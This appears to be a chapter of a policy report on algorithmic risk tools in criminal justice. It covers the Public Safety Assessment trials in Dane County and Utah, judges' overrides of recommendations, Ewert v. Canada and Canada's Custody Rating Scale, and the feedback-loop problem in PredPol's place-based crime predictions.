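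The points behind the score are public. On the scale for missed court dates, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a single missed date in the past two years. A defendant with all three has four points, which convert to a score of 4. A defence lawyer can check this in a minute, which Loomis's lawyer could not do with COMPAS.

Each court system writes its own matrix to turn combinations of scores into recommended release conditions, so the same defendant might be recommended for release in one county and bail in the next. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, and later studies found that it predicts well for all racial and ethnic groups. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. APPR also stresses that the judge always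 makes the final decision. That is legally true, but it does not show how much the advice changes what the judge does.

### Two randomised trials

Dane County in Wisconsin introduced the PSA in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities, and asked the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School to test it. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the court a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record behind them. Commissioners, the judicial officers who handle first hearings in the county, chose between cash bail, which the person must pay to get out, and a signature bond, which is only a promise to return. In every case, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

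*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 people from the first year of the trial and followed them for twelve months. About 40% were white men, 39% non-white men, 13% white women and 8% non-white women. Commissioners gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the score and 705 of the 948 in the group with it.

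*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The file holds the charges, the police account and, in a randomly chosen half of cases, the PSA. If automation bias were strong anywhere, it would likely appear here, because the judge works alone through electronic files.

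The table shows the share of all cases in each group in which the judge and the recommendation disagreed. The Dane County figures come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which uses almost the same data as the first analysis. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| | Dane County, score withheld | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score withheld | Utah, score shown |
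|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, though the recommendation was release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release, though the recommendation was stricter | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Any disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places the printout moved decisions towards the recommendation by about six percentage points. Judges who saw the advice still departed from it in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and more than half in Utah. When they departed, Dane County's commissioners were mostly more lenient than the recommendation, while Utah's judges were far harsher. The same figures imply that Utah judges who saw a recommendation of release still imposed cash bail about 72% of the time.

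Override rates can mislead as a measure of human control because officials may agree with a recommendation they haven't seen, as the columns for withheld scores show. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases when the score was withheld and 75.5% when they saw it, a net change of about one decision in eighteen. An auditor who knew only the second figure might conclude that they followed the score in three out of four cases. The same caution applies to override rates for OxRec in the Netherlands and for VioGén and RisCanvi in Spain.

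### Did the decisions get better?

Unnecessary cash bail is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a person held in jail would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Randomising whether judges see the score gets around part of the problem. Apart from chance differences, the groups with and without the score contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. So if the score adds one percentage point to the share of people who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, it must take one point off the share who get unnecessary cash bail, although nobody can identify those people.

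In the Dane County data on new crimes, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the score (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new offence, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with the score. Unnecessary bail was therefore about 0.7 points lower with the score. The share who got a signature bond and did offend also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

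They also estimated how the recommendations would have done with no human involved. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range, but it was narrow enough to show that the recommendations alone would have put more people on unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did. The gap was especially large for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, a language model given the PSA's inputs and instructions to act as a Dane County judge, was also harsher than the commissioners. It did not have the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so its results are weak evidence of what a newer model with the whole file could do.

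Human control did some good here. Commissioners who overrode the advice mostly chose a more lenient option, and the people they spared would often have stayed out of trouble. The problem may lie in the county's matrix rather than the scores, since a county can redraw its matrix to recommend cash bail less often.

In the first year's data, Imai and colleagues found that the score had no substantial effect on racial disparities in the commissioners' decisions. They found some sign that it made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. A comparison of white and non-white people can hide differences within each group, and the sample had too few women to analyse by race.

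*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results and confirmed that the score changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 on the new-arrest scale, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. The share of cases with a new offence was 28% with the score and 27% without, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

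The report gives two likely reasons. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Second, the type of bail seems to have made little difference. The lab estimates that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The rest would behave the same either way, so even a perfect score could not have helped much.

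Imai and colleagues build their Utah paper on this second point. A score like the PSA estimates what a person will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change that. Bail might keep one person out of trouble and push another with the same score into it, for instance by making them lose their job. This distinction would matter to a European court, because a measure that does not prevent the harm it targets fails the suitability step of the justification test, however accurate the prediction.

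Randomised trials are the best evidence on the effects of risk scores, but the trials in Dane County and Utah tested one tool, with particular matrices, at one stage of a case. Analysts also usually assume that each judge has a fixed readiness to follow advice, which *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) identifies as a weakness. If that readiness depends on how often judges receive advice, a trial that provides it in half the cases may not predict what happens when judges receive it in every case.

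### Kentucky, Virginia and the judges who beat the score

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision. The economist Megan Stevenson studied the effect in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only a little, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for regional differences in trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

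The economist Alex Albright reached less reassuring conclusions about the same reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). The law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more readily. This difference between counties could widen the statewide racial gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, but the difference in overrides could not arise that way.

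Before-and-after studies like these cover real cases on a scale no trial could match. However, other things change along with the law, and judges know things about a defendant that the database does not record. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a cleaner comparison. Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

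That effect is much bigger than the six points in Dane County and Utah, though it covers only borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakes, because the judge can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. A judge who follows the score to avoid political blame is exercising control in a sense, but not the kind that the human-control test is supposed to protect.

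Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing rather than for bail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. As in Kentucky, judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They were also lenient with young defendants, who are scored as risky because of their age. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to predict reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so a judge who overrides a score for that reason is applying the law.

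*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in one US city, using differences in how often judges release people to get round the selective labels problem. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

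*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes a follow-up analysis of what separates the better judges from the weaker ones. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address does little to predict who will misbehave. The better judges seemed to pick out the useful parts of the extra information in the file. The analysis covered only 62 judges, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

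### What perfect obedience might achieve

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tried to estimate what New York City would gain if judges let predictions decide whom to jail before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) used a machine-learning model trained on past bail cases, a more complex tool than the PSA's nine-factor checklist. Because defendants are assigned to judges roughly at random, the study could take the most lenient judges' caseload, simulate jailing more of those defendants in order of predicted risk until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compare the results.

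In the simulation, choosing whom to jail by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. Either gain could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here chiefly means missed court dates, the risk that judges are supposed to consider under New York law.

These figures are an upper limit because they assume that courts follow the ranking exactly, and no court in the studies above came close. The simulation also counts every departure from the ranking as an error. Some will be, but others will resemble the Virginia judges' leniency towards young people, where the law calls for something other than the best prediction. The result is consistent with the finding that Dane County's recommendations were worse than its commissioners' decisions. The New York model reordered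 defendants without jailing more of them, while Dane County's matrix simply recommended bail more often than the commissioners thought right.

### Experiments outside the courtroom

Laboratory studies can test conditions that no court would allow, such as giving people advice that the researchers know to be biased. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour with and without a risk score. Participants predicted better with the score, but not as well as the score alone. They were also poor at judging the score's accuracy and their own. They used the score unevenly, tending to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. A score that treats both groups alike can therefore still widen the gap between them.

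In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made people more sensitive to risk when deciding whom to detain, and this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A judge at a bail hearing has to weigh risk against liberty, and someone who sees a number for risk but none for liberty may give risk more weight without noticing.

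Neither experiment involved judges, real defendants or any consequences for a wrong answer. Professionals might do better, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found little reason to expect it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to be fair and others from one that was not. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow either. Fair advice reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own prejudices, and in interviews they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Hiring and lending differ from bail decisions, and there was no opposing lawyer to object. Still, the result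 should worry an EU authority that relies on a human reviewer to catch a discriminatory score.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the output, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that evidence of this kind does not support that assumption.

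Meaningful oversight usually requires a person who can override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. But people tend to override badly, and studies have found that explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Green adds, from older research on automation, that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than the original job.

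The second part of the argument does not depend on how well people perform. If an oversight rule makes a poor tool acceptable, the agency has less reason to fix or drop it, and the person using it gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leadership had bought a system with known weaknesses on Black faces. Green makes a similar criticism of the *Loomis* ruling, which upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without COMPAS, and asks why anyone would use a score that is never allowed to change a decision.

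The trials suggest that the first part of this argument is too sweeping. Dane County's commissioners made better decisions than the recommendations alone would have, and a tenth of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study beat the algorithm. Green's complaint that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight is out of date in Britain, where the 2025 Act and the ICO's draft guidance now attempt a definition. The second part has held up better. Dane County's commissioners had every power the ICO would ask for and used them freely, yet the PSA produced none of the improvements it was adopted to achieve.

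### Better oversight, and who oversees it

Green does not want to remove the human, and accepts that better design might help. One promising idea is to require officials to record a provisional decision before they see the score. This can improve their use of the advice, and it would also leave a record of what the score changed. Ordinary court files lack that information, which the table provides in its withheld-score columns.

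Another proposal is to require written reasons for overrides, sometimes with a supervisor's approval. Asking officials for brief reasons when they agree as well would keep agreement from becoming the easy option, though it would take more time. The EU Policy Lab recommends clear guidelines on when to override, and feedback to decision-makers on their performance and possible biases. Such feedback could show a judge who routinely jails people from other states that an out-of-state address predicts very little.

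Explanations of individual decisions will not reveal a pattern of unequal treatment, so an agency would also need to break down its override figures by judge, direction and race, as Albright did for Kentucky. Few seem to do so routinely. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends, among other things, clarifying the override procedures and monitoring how overrides affect decisions. It also advises against relying on the missed-court-date scores when deciding which services to offer.

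Green would put the main safeguard before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show by experiment that its staff make better decisions with it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would monitor overrides for racial disparities.

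The objection is that this takes a long time, and people meanwhile go on making bail decisions with the inconsistency that led courts to want a score. Dane County came closer to Green's model than most because it commissioned a serious experiment, but it ran the test on live cases. The county started the trial in 2017 and had the results in 2024.

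## Ewert v. Canada: a duty to check that a score works for Indigenous prisoners

Dane County tested its score, but Canada's federal prison service, the Correctional Service of Canada (CSC), relied for years on tools it had never validated for Indigenous prisoners. Indigenous people now make up about a third of the people it holds. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous prisoner, first complained about the tools in April 2000. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the law required CSC to check whether they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

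Ewert is Métis, one of the three Indigenous peoples that Canada's constitution recognises. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, after strangling and sexually assaulting two women in separate attacks in 1984. By the time of the ruling he had spent more than 30 years in medium and maximum security. He could have sought day parole from 1996 but waived every hearing.

Ewert challenged five tools. The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is a test for psychopathy that psychologists also use to assess the risk of reoffending. The VRAG and the SORAG estimate the risk of violent reoffending, the Static-99 estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending, and the VRS-SO estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people.

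### When the same score means something different

Every risk score assumes that the person being assessed resembles the people in the original sample in the ways that matter for risk. If this assumption fails for a cultural group, the tool lacks cross-cultural validity. It may rank people in that group less accurately, or the same score may correspond to a different chance of reoffending. Researchers have to check for these two problems separately, as Lee, Hanson and Blais did for two sexual-offence scales in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*. A test like the PCL-R has a further problem, because a psychologist might mistake a prisoner's reserve for a lack of feeling when it is considered polite where the prisoner grew up.

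CSC's own figures for another tool, the Criminal Risk Index, show both statistical problems. The index turns 38 facts about a man's criminal record into a score that helps decide which rehabilitation programme he attends. CSC's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) covers 24,972 men and gives the share who returned to federal custody for an offence within three years of release.

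| Score | Non-Indigenous men | Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 5% | 12% |
| 8 to 13 | 13% | 18% |
| 14 to 17 | 21% | 28% |
| 18 to 21 | 28% | 34% |
| 22 or more | 35% | 42% |

Among men with the lowest scores, about 12% of Indigenous men returned to custody, compared with 5% of non-Indigenous men. An Indigenous man in the lowest band had about the same chance of returning as a non-Indigenous man one band higher. The index was also less accurate at ranking Indigenous men by risk, with an AUC of 0.64 against 0.69 for non-Indigenous men. CSC nevertheless concluded that the index had excellent predictive validity for both groups, but it had tested the index on the same data it used to develop it.

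Ewert feared that the tools exaggerated his risk. The index instead understates Indigenous men's risk, and adjusting it so that each score meant the same thing for everyone would put more of them in higher bands. Whether that would be fair depends on why more of them return to custody. Public Safety Canada, the government department responsible for prisons, cites research that Indigenous people are more likely to be arrested and convicted, so some of the gap may reflect enforcement, as in Broward County.

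Doubts about these scores do not make unaided judgement better. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, a research review written after Ewert's case went to trial, found weaker predictive accuracy for Indigenous offenders. It still supported using validated tools until researchers understood the difference.

### Eighteen years to get a ruling

CSC never really disputed that it lacked the research. In answering Ewert's grievances, it acknowledged open questions about the tools and promised to get an independent opinion, but did not. It closed his complaint in 2005, saying that a review was under way. Federal courts dismissed his first legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was unfinished, and the judge who tried his case in 2015 found no evidence that CSC had ever completed it. *Recidivism risk assessment for aboriginal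 males* (Harris, Cousineau and colleagues, 2011) notes that CSC's own researchers had meanwhile recommended validation studies alongside the use of such tools.

At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to be culturally biased to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the judge, Michael Phelan, found her evidence of little help. He also found that CSC had used some of the scores as one factor in classifying Ewert's security level, refusing him escorted absences and deciding whether to recommend parole.

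Phelan ruled that CSC had broken its governing statute and the constitution. He barred it from using the results for Ewert and planned a wider order covering other Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2016, holding that Ewert had to prove that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people.

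In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the Correctional Service of Canada (CSC) had breached section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act. That section requires CSC to "take all reasonable steps" to keep the information it uses about an offender "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this required only good record-keeping, and that a score could be a strong or weak predictor but not "accurate". Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, pointed out that the section covers "any information". The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's opinion because science can validate them. Wagner took this as a further reason to require CSC to validate them.

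CSC had not taken reasonable steps. It had known of the concern since 2000, research was feasible, and it had studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. Wagner also relied on a principle in the same Act that prison policies must respect cultural differences, which he read as an instruction to pursue real equality in outcomes. To keep using the five tools, CSC at least had to investigate whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the answer, it might have to change how it used them or abandon them.

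Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented on this point. They thought section 24 concerned facts such as age and criminal record, which a prisoner can ask CSC to correct. In their view, a complaint about methods belonged in a judicial review of a particular decision. Their reading fits the neighbouring subsection better than the majority's, but it would have left Ewert with the procedures that had already failed to resolve his complaint.

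### What Ewert did and did not have to prove

Ewert made three claims on the same evidence and won one. The difference lay in what each required him to show.

| Claim | What he had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy duty, section 24(1) of the Act | CSC failed to take all reasonable steps to check the tools | Succeeded |
| Liberty and security, section 7 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms | Using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting reoffending | Failed |
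| Equality, section 15 of the Charter | The tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk and so led to harsher treatment | Failed |

Both Charter claims failed because of Hart's uncertainty. A tool that predicts somewhat less accurately for one group still has some connection to the aim of prediction, so its use is not arbitrary. On the equality claim, the evidence established a risk of lower accuracy, but the court said the trial judge could not have found from it that the tools actually overestimated anyone's risk.

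The same uncertainty helped Ewert under section 24(1), where he had to show that there were credible reasons to doubt the tools and that CSC had done nothing about those doubts. Much of the evidence of CSC's inaction came from its own replies and from a former head of its research branch. The Court of Appeal's test would have been nearly impossible for a prisoner to meet, because it required the study that CSC had failed to carry out.

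Ewert won a declaration that CSC had breached its duty, but it did not overturn any decision about him or restore Phelan's ban. He would have to start new proceedings to get anything more. Matychuk's commentary on the case is aptly titled *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

Other prisoners can use the reasoning in Ewert. Hill and Wolfe, lawyers who write on Indigenous people and the justice system, argue that CSC's obligations extend beyond risk assessment to everything it does, because the court based them on the Act. The reasoning is harder to apply in criminal courts, since section 24(1) binds only CSC. In *R. v. Gracie* (2019), quoted in Alexi's *Is there any case law that supports the argument*, a man appealing in Ontario cited Ewert to challenge the experts who had assessed his risk. In such cases, the ruling can affect how much weight a judge gives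 the evidence, but it creates no duty to test the risk tools.

### The Custody Rating Scale and the staff who override it

CSC's main validation work since the ruling concerns the Custody Rating Scale, which Ewert had not challenged. The scale recommends minimum, medium or maximum security for each new prisoner. Five items, such as earlier prison incidents and drug use, are used to predict behaviour in custody, and seven, such as sentence length and past convictions, concern public safety. A prisoner with at least 95 points on the first part or 134 on the second is rated maximum security. A parole officer then makes a separate assessment, and the head of the prison normally decides the security level.

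The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) reported that CSC had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Between April 2018 and December 2021, CSC placed 6% of white men, 11% of Indigenous men and 15% of Black men in maximum security on admission. Indigenous women made up 40% of the women admitted and 69% of those sent to maximum security. The auditors singled out age as a cause. The scale counts it twice, at sentencing and at first federal admission, and Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average at admission. But age predicts misconduct in prison, so removing it would probably make the scale somewhat less accurate.

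CSC published new studies the following year. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) followed 5,967 men starting new sentences. Of those the scale rated minimum security, 39% were later involved in a prison incident, compared with 68% of those rated medium and 93% of those rated maximum. The AUC was 0.70, but 0.58 for men returned to prison after a failed release. A companion study by the same researchers, *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023), also concluded that the scale is valid.

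The men's results deserve less confidence than the researchers give them. The researchers counted a man as involved in an incident whether he was the instigator or the victim, so if a man rated dangerous was assaulted, his rating counted as correct. Some of the 93% may also be a result of the placement the scale recommended, because CSC watches men in maximum-security prisons more closely and houses them with others it considers dangerous.

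The auditors found that staff overrode the scale in 30% of assessments, and nearly half of those overrides raised the security level. CSC would therefore pass any test of human control that only counted how often staff disagreed with the scale. But staff raised the security level of 46% of Indigenous men whom the scale rated minimum, compared with 33% of non-Indigenous men. For women, the figures were 53% and 27%. Staff lowered only 10% of medium ratings for Indigenous prisoners, compared with 19% for others. By contrast, most overrides for Black prisoners lowered their security level.

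Overall totals can hide this pattern. Correctional Service of Canada's *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS)* covers men admitted between 2013 and 2019. The scale rated 21% of Indigenous men and 11% of white men as maximum security. After staff made their decisions, the shares were 12% and 7%. Overrides therefore halved the gap at the maximum level, from 10 percentage points to 5.

The result is different for minimum security. If 100 Indigenous men arrived with the scores in those data (19 minimum, 60 medium and 21 maximum), the override rates that the auditors found would keep about 10 of the 19 at minimum and move 6 of the 60 down to it, for a total of 16. At the rates for non-Indigenous prisoners, the total would be 24. The calculation mixes two periods and is only approximate, but it suggests that unequal overrides kept about 8 in every 100 Indigenous men out of minimum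 security. People who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

Staff may have had good reasons for these overrides. Indigenous men whom they moved up from minimum to medium were involved in incidents more often than those they left at minimum (50% against 31%), although the problems with counting incidents apply here too. Since 2019 the law has allowed CSC to consider an Indigenous person's social history, such as family separation and the loss of culture, when assessing risk only if it does not raise the risk level. CSC's policy also required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate options, such as a healing lodge, could reduce the risk. The auditors read the files of 20 cases in which staff had overridden the scale upwards and found no sign in any of them that staff had done so. A manager had to approve every override, but CSC did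 not monitor whether staff had considered social history properly.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

CSC accepted the auditors' recommendations to review the scale with outside experts and monitor overrides. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts asked CSC to report on changes to the scale and the reasons for overrides. Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that CSC was still developing a tool to help staff weigh social history and personal strengths. CSC was also examining whether statistical cut-offs could improve its ratings of factors that change over time, and setting up an Indigenous advisory circle for its research. The ruling has had some influence outside the federal system, where BC Corrections' *Revealing Research & Evaluation Newsletter* (2023) discusses Ewert alongside British Columbia's review of its own tools.

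Ivan Zinger, the prison ombudsman, wrote in the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) that disparities had persisted in the six years since Ewert and in some cases worsened. Hill (2025) reported in *Departing Correctional Services investigator cites frustration with government inaction* that Zinger had announced in 2025 that he would leave two years early, frustrated by official inaction on human rights and mental health. According to Justice Department figures quoted in Sinclair (2026), *Indigenous offenders need a new path to justice*, Indigenous adults make up 4% to 5% of the population and 32% to 33% of federal prisoners. Arrests and sentencing produce most of that imbalance before CSC scores anyone, so it is a poor measure of whether the tools have improved.

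### Is a duty to test easier to enforce?

A breach of the duty to check is easier to prove than discriminatory effects. A prisoner can show that an agency ignored a credible warning without access to thousands of files, and a judge can decide the point without choosing between the definitions of fairness that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. Proving discriminatory effects requires evidence that the agency usually holds, if anyone does. This is less of an obstacle when the state must explain a disparity. Under the approach the European Court of Human Rights took in *D.H.*, figures like the Auditor General's might have been enough to make the state justify its tools.

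The two routes can also work together, since the next claimant can use a published validation study for the numbers that Ewert lacked. The equality duty on British police rests on the similar idea that a public body should find out how its tools affect different groups.

But an agency can satisfy a duty to test with a weak study, and here CSC chose the outcomes and its own staff ran the analysis, although academics advised them. Even a sound study of predictive accuracy would not show whether the Custody Rating Scale's effects are justified. The scale may predict incidents well among Indigenous men and still send them to maximum security at nearly twice the rate of white men. Nor would such a study test staff decisions to override the scale.

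The remedy is the other weakness. CSC could keep using the five tools after the declaration while it worked out what research to do, and Ewert would have had to sue again to stop it. Phelan's planned order would have reversed this incentive to delay by barring CSC from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until it had a study to justify them.

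## PredPol: predicting crime by place and the feedback loop

Unlike COMPAS, the PSA and the Canadian prison tools, which scored people who could at least dispute the result, PredPol scored squares on a map. Residents of a high-ranked square had no score of their own to dispute, though the ranking could bring more police to their street. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol, and it went on sale to American police forces in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

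### From crime reports to boxes on a map

PredPol used three facts about each recorded crime: its type, place and time. It divided a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, and estimated how much crime to expect in each. The method came from models of earthquake aftershocks. A burglary, like an earthquake, raises the chance of another one nearby for a while, because burglars often go back to a street where they have succeeded. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the crime rate in a box at time *t*:

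$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

The first term, *μ*, is the box's background rate. Each past crime, at time *t*ᵢ, adds a boost that fades. The parameter *θ* is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and *ω* is how fast the boost fades.

Suppose a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, with *θ* at 0.3 and *ω* at 0.1 per day. Burglaries one, three and ten days ago add 0.027, 0.022 and 0.011, which raises the rate to 0.08, four times the usual level. The box would probably go near the top of the list. At that rate, a burglary would still happen there on only about one day in thirteen.

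Officers got the boxes on a map at the start of a shift. In Los Angeles, each police division in a trial of the software had twenty boxes a day, and officers could visit them when they had time between calls. The company expected the sight of a patrol to deter offenders, so success would mean fewer crimes and possibly fewer arrests.

### How the loop works

PredPol learned from recorded crime, which includes incidents that victims and witnesses report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. Discovered incidents depend on where officers patrol, which creates the risk of a feedback loop. If the software ranks a neighbourhood high, police patrol it more and record offences there that they would have missed in areas they patrol less. The next forecast then ranks the neighbourhood higher still.

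Ensign and colleagues modelled the feedback loop with one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Each colour's share of the balls represents one neighbourhood's share of recorded crime. Every day the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in B, patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4% of the time. The table shows what happens instead.

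| Share of patrols going to B | Chance that the next recorded crime is in B |
|---|---|
| 40% | 42.3% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

The second figure is always higher than the first, so B's share tends to keep rising, even past the correct value. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run every patrol goes to B, though with rates this close the drift would be very slow. If the two rates were identical, the split would settle at a random level that depends on the initial records and early luck, and the system would never detect that the neighbourhoods were the same.

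Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally, the model's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, slightly above the correct 52.4%. The distortion grows with the gap between the two areas' crime rates. At rates of 10% and 20%, B should get 67% of patrols but gets 73%. Victims usually report a stolen car, but hardly anyone reports a drug sale, so the danger depends heavily on the type of crime.

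The proposed correction is to keep all the reported crimes but discard some of the discovered ones. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, they should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B, which cancels out the effect of their own presence. A force could do this without access to the vendor's code, since only the input data change. In a simulation with drug-use estimates for two Oakland neighbourhoods, the uncorrected urn model eventually sent every patrol to one of them, while the corrected model sent about 57% there, in line with the estimates. But the correction assumes that reports and discoveries both reflect true crime rates. It may not work if residents of one area rarely call the police, or if officers there record offences they would overlook elsewhere.

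### Simulated cities

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study that made the feedback loop a public issue, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to areas like these. Black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to be subject to targeted policing, though surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added arrests to the records for the targeted areas, the algorithm predicted more and more crime there.

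PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Some customers used the software to predict them anyway. The Markup (2021), an American non-profit newsroom, found almost 9,600 predictions of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said that the company advised against this but that police agencies made their own decisions.

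Reported crime is not a neutral measure either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where people seldom called the police got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted. This error leaves victims without protection instead of bringing too many patrols.

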